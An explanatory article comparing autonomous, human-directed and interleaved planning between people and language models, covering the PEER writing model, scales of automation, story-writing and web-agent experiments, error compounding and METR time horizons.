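# Who writes the plan: autonomous, human-directed and interleaved work with language models

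## What are the three ways of dividing planning between a person and a language model?

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue a piece of writing one fragment at a time. People use these models to draft articles, repair software, search the web and analyse data, and most of these jobs take several steps. The model can decide on the steps and do the work alone, a person can decide on them and leave the work to the model, or the two can take turns deciding. *PEER* (Schick, Dwivedi-Yu et al., 2022) tried all three with a single writing model, whose name stands for "Plan, Edit, Explain, Repeat". The paper's vocabulary also suits later, far more capable systems.

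### Plans and execution

A plan is a statement in words, made before the work, of what to do next or in what order. PEER's plans are short, such as "add more information", "fix grammar errors" and "use simpler language". Execution turns a plan into text or action. In PEER, this is an edit to a passage, while in other systems it may be a command, a search or a click. A step is one plan and its execution. PEER can also write an explanation of what it has changed, sometimes in the same words as the plan, but an explanation comes after the edit and can't alter it.

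The mechanism is simple enough to write down. Let x_t stand for the text after t steps, D_t for a few background documents and p_t for the plan. PEER produces the plan and the new text as one continuous string, plan first, so the probability of the pair splits into two factors:

p(p_t, x_{t+1} | x_t, D_t) = p(p_t | x_t, D_t) × p(x_{t+1} | x_t, D_t, p_t)

The left-hand factor is planning and the right-hand factor is execution. When a person types a plan, it becomes the start of the text, and the model continues from it just as it would from its own plan. The new text becomes the input to the next step, and the loop ends when a step changes nothing or when it reaches a preset limit.

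A written plan lets people change a model's decisions before the model carries them out. Suppose a model writes an encyclopedia entry in one pass and devotes half of it to a minor quarrel. The reader can accept the entry, rewrite it or ask for another, but correcting the emphasis on the quarrel now means changing several paragraphs. If the model had first written a plan that included "add a section on the quarrel", the reader could have deleted that line.

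How much a person gains from that line depends on its wording. The plan "add more information" doesn't specify which information, so someone who approves it has approved very little. Schick and colleagues compared several plans for the same edit, adding a citation to a sentence. With the plan "add citation", PEER assigned the words of the correct new text an average probability of 0.16. With "add reference to Napoles et al., 2017", the average was 0.26. This is only one example, but it fits the expectation that a more specific plan leaves the model less to decide during execution.

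Many of the newer systems are agents. Lassiter and Bent (2026) report in *Defining AI Agents* that the word still has no accepted definition. OpenAI's definition emphasizes completing tasks independently, while Anthropic's emphasizes that the model directs its own process and tool use. For planning, it is enough to define an agent fairly narrowly, as a language model that acts through tools over many steps and sees the results of its actions. PEER does not quite qualify, because it revises a passage using documents supplied to it. The distinction matters in practice because a person can undo a bad edit to a draft but cannot recall an email that an agent has sent.

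### One entry, three arrangements

In autonomous work, the model writes and executes its own plans without human involvement. In human-directed work, which Schick and colleagues call the "manual" mode, the model executes plans that a person wrote. In interleaved work, which they call the "collaborative" mode, the person and the model take turns proposing steps.

The table below shows plans for writing a short encyclopedia entry on a lighthouse, starting from an empty page and three reference documents. The person's plans are the ones Schick and colleagues used for every entry in their test. The model's plans are invented for this example, except "remove unsourced claim", which PEER wrote in a demonstration session.

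| Step | Autonomous | Human-directed | Interleaved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model: "create page" | Person: "Create page" | Person: "Create page" |
| 2 | Model: "add year of construction" | Person: "Add more information" | Model: "add year of construction" |
| 3 | Model: "remove unsourced claim" | Person: "Add more information" | Person: "Add more information" |
| 4 | Model: continues until the text stops changing or the limit comes | | Model: "remove unsourced claim" |
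| 5 | | | Person: "Add more information" |

The model writes every sentence of the entry in all three columns. The columns differ only in who writes the plans, and so in what knowledge goes into them. For example, a person may know that readers come to this page for the shipwrecks, and the model may identify a claim that none of the three documents supports.

### Who proposes, and who may refuse

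The three arrangements differ in who proposes the plan. They don't specify who may approve it, change it or stop the work, though people discussing "autonomy" often confuse proposing a plan with having control over it. A person may be able to veto all of a plan they had no part in writing, or may write the plan themselves and then have no way to stop the work.

Miller (2005), in *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation*, a report for the US Air Force, uses a travel booking to show how planning can be divided. An employer can tell an assistant to get them to Los Angeles on Monday, or can name the booking site, ask for a non-stop flight and add a car and a hotel. The short instruction leaves more of the planning to the assistant. With either instruction, the employer can decide whether the assistant must get approval for each choice. Miller grades the assistant's authority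 from full authority, through having to inform the supervisor and being open to override, down to needing approval before acting. Below that, the assistant may only recommend, or only comment on the supervisor's own plan. The grade can vary within one job. In Miller's example of a drone flight, the automation might need approval to launch the aircraft, have full authority over the route and only recommend how to photograph the target.

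Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, apply a similar idea to language models. They keep the agent, its tools and the request the same and vary only the user's role. In the request, the user wants to understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

| Role of the person | Who drafts the plan | What the person may do before execution | What the person may do during execution |
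|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Person | Write and change all of it | Call on the agent, accept or ignore its suggestions |
| Collaborator | Agent, then both | Edit, add or delete steps | Take over any part of the work |
| Consultant | Agent | Ask for changes, after which the agent redrafts | Pause the agent, comment, ask it to redo a step |
| Approver | Agent | Read it | Allow or refuse certain actions, resolve blockages |
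| Observer | Agent | Nothing | Read the log, switch the agent off |

In four of the five rows, the agent writes the first draft of the plan. The collaborator's position therefore differs from the observer's almost entirely in the two right-hand columns, rather than in who writes the draft. Only the observer's row describes a fully autonomous arrangement.

In co-planning, a person edits or approves the model's plan before execution starts. It belongs to the collaborator and the consultant, in the "before execution" column. *Magentic-UI* (2025), which describes an agent with an editable plan, gives several reasons why co-planning might help. The user may know how the job should be done, or may plan better than the agent in some fields. Having seen the plan, the user may also need to watch the execution less closely, though this assumes the agent keeps to the plan.

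An approval prompt is a request for a person to allow one specific action before it runs. It belongs in the "during execution" column and is the approver's main tool. In Feng and colleagues' example, the user tells the agent beforehand to ask whenever it reaches a login screen. The agent displays its plan but does not wait for comments on it. The user can therefore refuse a risky login and still get a report that answers the wrong question, because none of the prompts concerned the question. Co-planning, by contrast, covers the whole design of the work but happens before any action has taken place.

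An agent's capability limits the choice of row in the table but does not determine it. Feng and colleagues reject the assumption that people move down the rows as models improve, and I think their examples support them. A very capable agent has little autonomy if its developer makes it consult the user before every action, and a weak one can run unattended on a simple, well-bounded task.

Real systems mix the arrangements, often within a single job. A person may give the agent the reading and summarising but keep the hypotheses and data analysis. According to Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), people make about 70 per cent of the planning decisions and 20 per cent of the execution decisions in coding sessions. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) separates the authority to start a task, to break it into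 parts and to execute it, and allows a participant to have different levels of autonomy in different tasks.

### The older scales of automation

Engineers faced the same problem long before language models. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied the remote control of underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. Fully autonomous machines for such work did not exist, so the report describes ten levels between manual control and full automation. At level 1 the person does everything. At levels 2 to 4 the computer offers a full set of options, then a short list, then a single suggestion. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the person vetoes in time. At levels 7 to 9 it acts first, and the levels differ in whether it tells the person afterwards, while at level 10 it acts and ignores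 the person.

The lower part of this scale mostly concerns proposals and the upper part mostly concerns authority, so a single number has to cover both. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, add that the original table covered only "a single elemental decisive step", and that later researchers stretched it to whole activities. An agent that takes fifty actions under one plan has no single level in the 1978 sense. The original table also listed separate functions, such as getting options, selecting one, approving it and starting the action, which the familiar condensed list obscures.

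Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, made the scale more flexible by dividing a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing a response and carrying it out. Each stage can have its own degree of automation, so planning and execution can be automated to different degrees. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, built three versions of an aid for operators of a simulated life-support system. One version only diagnosed a fault. Another also listed the necessary repairs, which the operator made by hand. The most automated version made the repairs itself once the operator had confirmed the diagnosis and plan. In the version with the list, the machine plans and the person executes, which is the reverse of the human-directed arrangement.

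These scales are still in use. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces their development from 1978 to the five roles of Feng and colleagues, and uses those roles to decide how strictly an organisation should govern an agent. The older research also suggests that shared planning may not combine the strengths of both sides. In an experiment with a dynamic control task, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) found that people and a system generating options together did worse than either generating them alone. Such control tasks are very different from writing or programming, so the result may not hold there.

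### What a comparison has to measure

Quality, the most obvious measure, is whether the code passes its tests or how closely an entry matches one that experienced editors wrote. Control is whether the result follows the person's intent. A result can be high in quality but miss that intent, as when someone who wanted an entry on the lighthouse's shipwrecks gets an accurate and well-written one on its architecture.

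Human effort also matters, because a person who plans every step may get exactly the right result but save hardly any time. Feng and colleagues propose a test that links effort to quality. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it misses the pass mark, a user gives approvals in the next round, then advice, then closer help, until the agent passes. The result is the least user involvement the agent needs to pass. The test would still be a poor measure of control, because the tasks have a fixed standard of success and the user has no wishes of their own.

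Lastly, an intervention at a given moment may rescue a job that was going wrong, arrive too late to matter, or spoil a job that would have succeeded. Feng and colleagues say the last can happen when the material is too complex for the user to follow, because the user's involvement then introduces errors the agent would have avoided. An average over whole jobs cannot separate these effects, so researchers need to compare the same job from the same point, with and without the intervention.

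## How did the first direct comparison of the three arrangements come out?

In the PEER experiment, Schick and colleagues gave one model the same 400 writing tasks under each of the three arrangements. The articles came out slightly closer to the real Wikipedia text when people wrote the plans than when the model wrote its own, and alternating between the two added almost nothing. However, the human plans were the same three short phrases for every article, and nobody steered the writing of any individual article.

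### How PEER learned to plan

In 2022, language models wrote a text in one pass and couldn't go back to revise it. Schick and colleagues, most of them at Meta AI, wanted a model that writes more like people do, by drafting, taking suggestions and revising repeatedly. They released PEER in August of that year, and ICLR, a machine-learning conference, published a revised version of the paper in 2023.

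One example concerns Golden Guinea Breweries, a Nigerian company whose article gives the wrong founding date. The plan, which may come from a person or from the model, is "Fix incorrect information". One of the background documents, from a financial website, gives the year as 1962. PEER corrects the date, cites the document and adds the explanation "Corrected founding date".

PEER's training data came from Wikipedia, which keeps past versions of its articles and editors' comments on their changes. Schick and colleagues used each comment as both the plan and the explanation for its edit. They discarded edits by bots, edits that were later reverted and edits to more than two paragraphs. They trained PEER, which has 3 billion parameters, on about five million of the remaining edits. Each edit came with up to three web documents, preferably ones that the edited paragraphs cited.

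A comment is an imperfect substitute for a plan. Editors write it when they save a change, so it describes work already done, and it may be vague or missing. To get better plans, Schick and colleagues trained sister models on the same data with the parts in a different order. One of these, PEER-Explain, receives the text before and after an edit and describes the change. For each edit, they drew ten descriptions e¹, …, e¹⁰ and kept the one that made the real edit most probable for the main model:

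new plan = the eʲ with the highest p(x_{t+1} | x_t, D_t, eʲ)

A description that repeats an edit's new words would easily score highest, but it would teach the model little about following instructions. Schick and colleagues therefore required 80 per cent of the plans to describe the edit without using any of its words. They also required 80 per cent to begin with a verb, as an instruction would.

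In the published version, Schick and colleagues report a small check in which three of the team compared 50 generated descriptions with the editors' original comments, without knowing which was which. They preferred the generated one 59 per cent of the time and the editor's 28 per cent. Training on generated plans also raised PEER's average score on six editing tasks from 42.0 to 43.6 on SARI, which measures whether a model adds, deletes and keeps the right words.

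Another related model, PEER-Undo, takes a finished text and predicts what it looked like one edit earlier. Schick and colleagues used it to create practice edits for kinds of writing that had no edit history in the training data, such as questions on a gardening forum. The plans it predicted did not match the edits it had undone, so PEER-Explain rewrote them. A fourth model, PEER-Document, wrote reference documents for edits whose real sources were unavailable. All of this training concerned one edit at a time, and researchers trained models on collaboration itself only later.

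### The test on 400 introductions

Schick and colleagues collected the introductions of 500 Wikipedia articles, each with three reference documents. They used 100 to adjust settings and the other 400 for the test. Every run started from an empty page. As in the lighthouse example, the human-directed runs used "Create page" and then "Add more information" twice. The interleaved runs used the same three plans, with two of PEER's own between them.

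They also trained a comparison model, WikiLM, that writes the whole passage in one pass from the title and the documents. It started from the same language model as PEER and learned from the same edits, but never saw the earlier version of a text.

| Arrangement | Plans from people | Plans from PEER | Length penalty | Rouge-1 | Rouge-2 | Rouge-L | QuestEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pass (WikiLM) | 0 | 0 | 5.0 | 38.4 | 16.9 | 27.3 | 38.7 |
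| Autonomous | 0 | all | 5.0 | 37.7 | 15.8 | 26.2 | 40.6 |
| Human-directed | 3 | 0 | 2.0 | 39.4 | 17.0 | 28.1 | 41.1 |
| Interleaved | 3 | 2 | 2.0 | 39.5 | 17.2 | 28.4 | 41.0 |

Rouge-1 measures how many words a generated text shares with a human-written one, here the real Wikipedia introduction. Chin-Yew Lin introduced the Rouge measures in *ROUGE* (2004) to judge automatic summaries. The usual version combines precision P, the share of the generated words that also occur in the human text, with recall R, the share of the human text's words that also occur in the generated one. The score is 2PR/(P + R), which the table multiplies by 100. Rouge-2 does the same with pairs of neighbouring words, and Rouge-L uses the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order.

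Rouge-1 measures similarity of wording, so it is a poor test of whether a statement is true. Suppose the real introduction is "The lighthouse opened in 1874 and closed in 1990", which has nine words. A model that writes "The lighthouse opened in 1847" has the date wrong, but four of its five words match, so P is 4/5, R is 4/9 and the score is 57. "The lighthouse began operating in 1874" is correct but scores 53, because only four of its six words match.

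*QuestEval* (Scialom, Dray and colleagues, 2021) is a better test of accuracy, because it compares the generated text with the source documents and needs no human-written version. It uses one program to write questions and another to answer them. For precision, the first program writes questions about the generated text, and the second answers them from the documents. For example, the answer to "When did the lighthouse open?" might be 1847 in the text but 1874 in the documents, which counts as a mismatch. For recall, the questions come from the documents, and the score depends on how many can be answered from the generated text, with more weight on the important ones. QuestEval then combines precision and recall with the same formula as Rouge.

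Scialom and colleagues measured how well QuestEval and Rouge-1 scores correlate with expert ratings of news summaries, on a scale where 100 is perfect correlation. Averaged over four qualities, QuestEval reached 33.5, against 11.8 for Rouge-1 with one human-written summary as a reference. On factual consistency alone, the figures were 42.0 and 11.0. QuestEval therefore matches expert ratings more closely, though 42 is still far from perfect, and the results may not hold for encyclopedia introductions.

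### What could have produced the gains

The interleaved articles scored 0.1 points higher than the human-directed ones on Rouge-1 and 0.1 points lower on QuestEval. To test whether such small gaps are meaningful, Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, checked how often Rouge-1 and human judges put two summarisation systems in the same order. Their measure of agreement, Kendall's τ, is 1 if the two rankings agree on every pair and about 0 if they agree no more often than chance. For systems less than 0.5 points apart, τ was 0.08 on one dataset and 0.0 on another.

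These estimates rest on few comparisons. One of the datasets has 16 systems, with only about 24 pairs that close. Still, a gap of 0.1 is little reason to think that readers would prefer the interleaved articles. Interleaving also gained 0.2 points on Rouge-2 and 0.3 on Rouge-L, but these scores compare the same texts with the same Wikipedia introductions, so they add little independent evidence.

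The 1.7-point gap between the autonomous and human-directed articles is harder to dismiss and may well be real. It is larger than the half-point differences that Deutsch and colleagues found uninformative, but smaller than the gaps of 5 to 10 points that they expect Rouge to rank correctly. But the human plans contained nothing about any particular article, so the gain can't have come from a person's knowledge of the subject.

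The phrases may have helped by indicating the type of task to PEER. WikiLM received a special marker whenever it had to write an introduction. Schick and colleagues describe no such marker for PEER, but "Create page" may have served the same purpose. "Add more information" may also have kept PEER from using steps on minor repairs, which are common in Wikipedia's edit history and so likely to appear among PEER's own plans. If this is right, the 1.7 points measure the value of specifying the type of task. A programmer could write the three phrases into the software once, and the system would produce the same articles with no person involved.

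Length is another possibility. A program that searches for the most probable text tends to choose a short one, because each added word lowers the probability of the whole text. The length penalty in the table corrects for this, and in its usual form a higher value favours longer texts. Schick and colleagues added it because WikiLM otherwise wrote rather short introductions. For each arrangement, they chose the value that gave the best Rouge-1 score on the 100 articles they had set aside. This gave every arrangement a fair chance at a high score, but the value was 5.0 for autonomous work and 2.0 for the two arrangements with human plans.

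Such settings matter because Rouge-1 is sensitive to length. *Discrete Optimization for Unsupervised Sentence Summarization with Word-Level Extraction* (2020) includes a test of writing headlines crudely, by copying the first few words of the source. Copying about 18 words instead of 8 raised Rouge-1 by 4.2 points, more than twice the gap between the autonomous and human-directed articles. Summaries of different lengths can also get similar scores. *Revisiting the Gold Standard* (2022) describes two news summarisers with nearly equal Rouge-1 scores, one of which wrote summaries about 40 per cent longer than the other's. Schick and colleagues' results table gives no lengths, so the human-directed articles may have had better content or may just have been closer in length to the originals.

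The interleaved runs also had more steps than the human-directed runs, five rather than three, so even a clear advantage for interleaving might have come from the extra revision. A human-directed run with five plans would have been the natural comparison. Extra steps can help or harm, depending on the task. When Schick and colleagues ran a version of PEER three times over the same sentences instead of once, its score for correcting grammar rose from 59.0 to 63.3, but on a task of removing biased wording, the share of sentences it got exactly right fell from 32.7 to 12.4 per cent.

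The search program that found the reference documents had access to the finished text, which nobody has when writing a new article. All the arrangements benefited from this, so it doesn't obviously favour one of them. But choosing sources is a large part of planning an article, and making that choice in advance removed another way a person might have contributed.

The comparison between writing in steps and writing in one pass gives a clearer result. Every version of PEER beat WikiLM on QuestEval, by 1.9 to 2.4 points. The autonomous version used the same length penalty as WikiLM, so that setting can't explain its lead. In the first version of the paper, Schick and colleagues wrote that this demonstrated the benefit of repeated updating for staying faithful to the documents, but in the published version they wrote only that it suggested this. When they read the introductions, they still found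 many false or unsupported statements.

On Rouge-1, WikiLM, the one-pass model, scored 38.4 and autonomous PEER 37.7. Schick and colleagues attribute the gap to training. When an edit replaces a single word, PEER learns only to make that replacement, while WikiLM learns to write the whole passage. PEER therefore had less practice at writing from scratch, which the test required. The human-directed version of PEER beat WikiLM by one point on Rouge-1 but by only 0.1 on Rouge-2.

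Another part of the same paper gives better evidence for the value of a human plan. Schick and colleagues took 4,000 real Wikipedia edits and gave PEER the editors' own comments as plans. PEER reproduced the edit exactly in 23.1 per cent of cases, compared with 18.0 per cent for a version trained and tested without plans. The editors knew what change they wanted, and their comments conveyed some of that knowledge, which "Add more information" could not do. This comparison is therefore closer to real human direction than the test with 400 introductions, although each comment describes an edit that its author had already made.

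### What happened when a person took part

Schick and colleagues also wrote two short texts together with PEER, this time choosing their plans as they went. One was an encyclopedia entry about PEER. They gave a larger, 11-billion-parameter version of the model three documents: the paper's list of authors, its abstract and the caption of a figure. In their first four plans, they asked it to create the page, describe what the model can do, add a citation for its developer and add the four steps of the loop. PEER carried out all four, and cited the list of authors as evidence that Meta AI had developed the model.

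The fifth plan was "Add info on the scandal". There was no scandal, so none of the documents mentioned one, but PEER added a sentence about the Chinese government allegedly using it to censor the internet. For the next step, Schick and colleagues let the model write the plan. It wrote "remove unsourced claim" and deleted the sentence.

Here the human plan introduced the error, and the model's plan then corrected it. In a purely human-directed arrangement, the false sentence would have stayed until a person noticed it. An autonomous run would probably never have mentioned a scandal. The episode shows a benefit of taking turns that could not be seen in the test on 400 articles, because nobody in that test gave PEER a plan with a false premise.

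This is only one episode, though, and people influenced it more than the plans show. At every step, PEER produced three candidate edits and Schick and colleagues picked one. Readers see only the edits they picked, so they can't tell how often PEER would have removed the claim without help. The deletion also doesn't show that PEER can recognise a falsehood. "Remove unsourced claim" is the sort of comment Wikipedia editors write, and the sentence about the four steps stayed in the entry even though it had no citation either.

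The other text was a question about guacamole for a cooking forum, and PEER had no documents for it. PEER first added the tags "cheese" and "pasta", then removed them under a plan of its own. A person later asked it to "Add details about what I've tried so far" without giving any details. PEER wrote that the user had tried many types and found nothing that tasted good. As with the scandal, the model made something up when the plan required information it did not have.

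A review of PEER's errors suggests that this was a common problem. Schick and colleagues examined 100 cases in which the 11-billion-parameter version had produced a different edit from the Wikipedia editor's. Half contained no error, since there is often more than one good way to carry out a plan. The other 50 divided as follows:

| Fault | Cases |
|---|---|
| Unsupported information that the instruction required | 10 |
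| Other unsupported information | 6 |
| Unclear or extremely vague instruction | 12 |
| No change, or only part of the instruction carried out | 10 |
| Repeated phrases | 7 |
| Changes largely unrelated to the instruction | 5 |

In 22 of the 50 faulty cases, the problem started with the instruction. An example is a plan to add a date of birth that appears in none of the documents. A better model would still lack the date, although it could leave the text alone or ask for a source. PEER could not ask, because it could only respond to a plan by making an edit.

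Schick and colleagues acknowledge that they explored collaboration "only in a very limited way" and call for studies of whole sessions between people and models. Such studies would need a search program that works without the finished text and a way to judge writing that a person and a model produce together.

### An earlier experiment with human participants

Three years before PEER, *Plan, Write, and Revise* (Goldfarb-Tarrant, Feng and Peng, 2019) examined at which stage human help improves a story most. People worked with a system to write stories, and other people judged the results. The system's planner turned a title into a storyline, a list of five short phrases, one for each sentence. Its writer then turned the storyline into a five-sentence story. Both were small even for their time, with about 32 and 81 million parameters.

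Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues compared six conditions:

- In "machine only", nobody intervened.
- In "diversity only", a person could choose between models and adjust how unusual their output was.
- In "storyline only", a person worked on the plan with the system but could not change the story.
- In "story only", the system made the plan, and a person worked on the sentences.
- In "all", a person could change everything.
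- In "turn-taking", the person and the system wrote alternate sentences without a storyline. The person could edit the system's latest sentence but could not return to earlier ones.

The researchers recruited 30 people for each experiment through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Everyone had five minutes to write and used the system only once, with a title the researchers supplied. A separate group then rated the stories from 1 to 5, comparing eight stories with the same title. Each story received two ratings, and the researchers discarded stories whose ratings differed by more than two points, which left 241.

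| Condition | Overall quality | Coherence of events | Creativity | Relevance to the title |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story only | 3.70 | 4.24 | 4.04 | 3.96 |
| Turn-taking | 3.55 | 3.81 | 3.68 | 4.27 |
| All | 3.54 | 3.83 | 3.62 | 3.93 |
| Storyline only | 3.21 | 3.65 | 3.27 | 3.88 |
| Diversity only | 2.50 | 2.81 | 2.96 | 2.75 |
| Machine only | 2.34 | 2.54 | 2.68 | 2.46 |

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues report a gain of 10 to 50 per cent from working on both plan and story, compared with less interactive versions. The overall ratings fit that range, with "all" scoring about 10 per cent higher than "storyline only" and 51 per cent higher than "machine only". These differences are much larger than those in the PEER test, and they come from readers' judgements instead of word counts.

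When people helped only with the plan, overall quality rose from 2.34 to 3.21. This condition is the closest match to human-directed work because the model still wrote every sentence, although the system could also suggest storyline phrases. Quality was higher still, at 3.70, when people helped with the sentences but had no control over the plan. Two features of the experiment are reasons not to conclude from this that people should leave planning to the machine and work on the text.

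The story writer often left out unusual phrases from the storyline, because nothing in its design forced it to use them. A person could come up with an original plan and get a story without the original part. Many participants complained about this, and "storyline only" scored lowest when they were asked whether they would use the system again. The result may therefore reflect how badly this model executed plans. Later studies, in which people edit an outline before a far more capable model writes the draft, can better test the value of planning.

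The conditions also differed in who wrote the words. In "story only", "all" and "turn-taking", participants could type their own sentences. The researchers told participants to collaborate and threatened to reject work that participants had plainly written alone, but the ratings still partly measure how well people write. PEER's test had avoided this problem because the model wrote every sentence in every arrangement, but that test had no participants.

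Access to the plan as well as the sentences brought no further benefit, and "all" scored slightly below "story only". Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues suggest that five minutes was too short to learn to control two models. They suggest that turn-taking did well for a similar reason, because it was the simplest of the interactive conditions, and they expect its advantage to shrink as users gain experience. Turn-taking scored highest on relevance, though not by a statistically significant margin over the other leading conditions. It scored lower than "story only" on creativity and coherence, perhaps because participants could not change an earlier sentence to fit a later one.

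In three further experiments, participants could again change everything, but the researchers asked them to focus on creativity, relevance or coherence and promised a small bonus for success. Their stories improved on the quality they were asked to focus on, with creativity, for example, rising from 3.62 to 3.96. This showed that a person with a definite aim could move the result in the intended direction. The 400 PEER articles could not provide this simple test of control.

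Participants' ratings of their own stories were a poor guide to quality. Those in the "story only" condition rated their stories at 3.17 on average, lower than in any other condition except "diversity only", but readers gave those stories some of the highest ratings in the experiment.

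## What happens when the model plans and works alone?

Even when PEER worked alone, it planned only one edit at a time. An agent can also plan one step at a time, or it can plan the whole job before it starts. The choice matters more for an agent because a website can respond to an action in ways that a draft can't.

### Planning everything first, or one step at a time

*AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* (Shahnovsky and Dror, 2026) classifies agents that use websites by when they choose their actions. An agent that plans in full chooses a whole sequence of actions from the starting page alone. A step-by-step agent chooses one action based on the current page, waits for the next page and chooses again.

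To write a full plan, the agent must predict pages it has not seen. It can reasonably do this for an online shop, where the basket, the address form and the payment page come in a fixed order. The agent can check the whole sequence before acting, and rereading the plan at every step helps it keep to the original goal. Planning everything in advance suits a software deployment less well, because starting one may take several minutes and nobody can know beforehand whether it will succeed.

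Step-by-step planning relies on fewer assumptions about the site, but the agent must be able to recognise a good action from the current page, and an action that looks good may lead somewhere that is hard to get out of. Tree search reduces this risk by having the agent consider several actions, score each predicted result from 0 to 1 by how close it seems to the goal, and continue from the most promising one. This requires good predictions or a site where the agent can go back.

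Replanning is a compromise in which the agent follows a full plan until a page differs from what it expected, then writes a new plan from there. This works only if the agent notices the difference and its earlier actions have done no lasting damage.

### A comparison on 812 web tasks

Shahnovsky and Dror tested two of these forms on WebArena, a collection of 812 tasks on working websites that include a shop, a forum and a map. They knew of no web agent that strictly followed a full plan, so they built one and compared it with WebArena's own step-by-step agent. Both agents used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and could take at most 30 actions. Shahnovsky and Dror also completed 794 of the tasks by hand and recorded their steps. A language model then judged which of these steps each agent matched.

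| Measure | Full plan in advance | One step at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 36.29% | 38.41% |
| Human steps that the agent also took | 58% | 82% |
| The same, in successful runs only | 63% | 89% |
| Average number of steps (people needed 7.9) | 20.2 | 15.0 |
| Departures from the human path after which the agent returned to it | 31% | 36% |

The two agents differ by 24 points in their agreement with people but by only about two points in success. The difference in success is about 17 tasks, which could be due to chance. Even when the full-plan agent succeeded, it skipped more than a third of the steps that people had taken.

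One task, for example, is to find how long it takes to walk from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to Harvard and then drive to Boston's airport. After finding the first route, the person clicked "Reverse Directions" to make Harvard the starting point. The agent planned to type "Harvard University" into the box instead, which has the same effect but counts as a missed step. The plan also omitted selecting travel on foot, without which the map may give the wrong time for the walk. The measure treats the two omissions alike, although only the second could make the answer wrong. The human path is also imperfect, since the published version never switches the map from walking back to driving.

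The overall success rates call for some caution. Shahnovsky and Dror also give a rate for each of the five sites, and none exceeds 13 per cent, so they can't average 36 or 38. Their advice on when to use each form also doesn't follow from these figures. They recommend full plans for managing website content, where the full-plan agent completed fewer tasks, and step-by-step work for forums such as Reddit, where the full-plan agent completed more.

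The full-plan agent could depart from its plan, and it received the current page along with the plan at every step. The experiment therefore compares working with and without a written plan more than it tests blindly following one. Both agents also sometimes failed to carry out an action they had just announced.

### How errors add up over a long run

Suppose that a task takes n steps, that each step succeeds with probability p, and that any error ruins the result. If the errors are independent and nothing repairs them, the whole run succeeds with probability

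P(success) = p × p × … × p = pⁿ

With p = 0.99, a run of 10 steps succeeds about 90 per cent of the time and a run of 100 steps about 37 per cent. The chance of success falls to one half after 69 steps, or after 693 if the agent makes an error in only one step out of 1,000. On this model, cutting the error rate to a tenth lets the agent run about ten times as many steps with the same chance of success, so an improvement that is hard to see in a single step can matter a great deal over a whole job.

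Agents can repair some of their errors, however. A programming agent can run its tests, read the error message and fix the fault. If it repairs a share r of its errors before they do harm, the chance of getting through a step rises from p to

p′ = 1 − (1 − p)(1 − r)

With p = 0.99 and r = 0.5, a run of 100 steps succeeds about 61 per cent of the time. With r = 0.9, it succeeds about 90 per cent of the time, even though the agent makes as many errors. To repair an error, the agent needs some sign that something is wrong. A failed test provides one, but a misunderstood request usually doesn't.

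Errors can also make later errors more likely. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), even when models were given the plan and all the knowledge they needed to execute it, their accuracy fell as the tasks got longer, partly because a model that has its own mistakes in front of it tends to make more. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, treats the independence of errors as a useful starting assumption that the evidence has not confirmed. Long runs tend either to go well or to go badly off course, and researchers can't yet reliably predict which.

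Data from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, also fit the simple formula poorly. METR gives an agent each task six times. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports GPT-5's results on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. The model, from August 2025, always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If every attempt had an even chance of success, all six would have the same result on only about 3 per cent of tasks, since 2 × (1/2)⁶ = 1/32. The outcome must therefore depend heavily on what a particular task requires, as well as on its length.

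### How long a task can models finish alone?

METR expresses a model's ability as a time horizon. Skilled professionals first do a set of tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and computer security, and METR records how long they take. It then fits a curve to the agents' results on the same tasks:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)ᵇ)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. H is called the 50 per cent time horizon because the formula gives one half when t = H. A five-hour horizon refers to the time a person needs, not the time the agent works. The agent usually finishes the tasks it can do several times faster than a person.

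| METR's measurement | Model | 50 per cent horizon, in human time |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | About 50 minutes |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | About 2 hours 17 minutes |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | About 5 hours |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | About a working week |

The longest horizons are the least certain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95 per cent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. The interval is this wide because METR's tasks had become too easy to separate the best models, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours on those tasks were unreliable. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's results for a new set with much longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to *AI Can Now Finish a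 Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months, but most of the human completion times in the new set are estimates.

The trend is more reliable than any single figure. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent, but the horizons could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. However, each doubling may not represent the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for models. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

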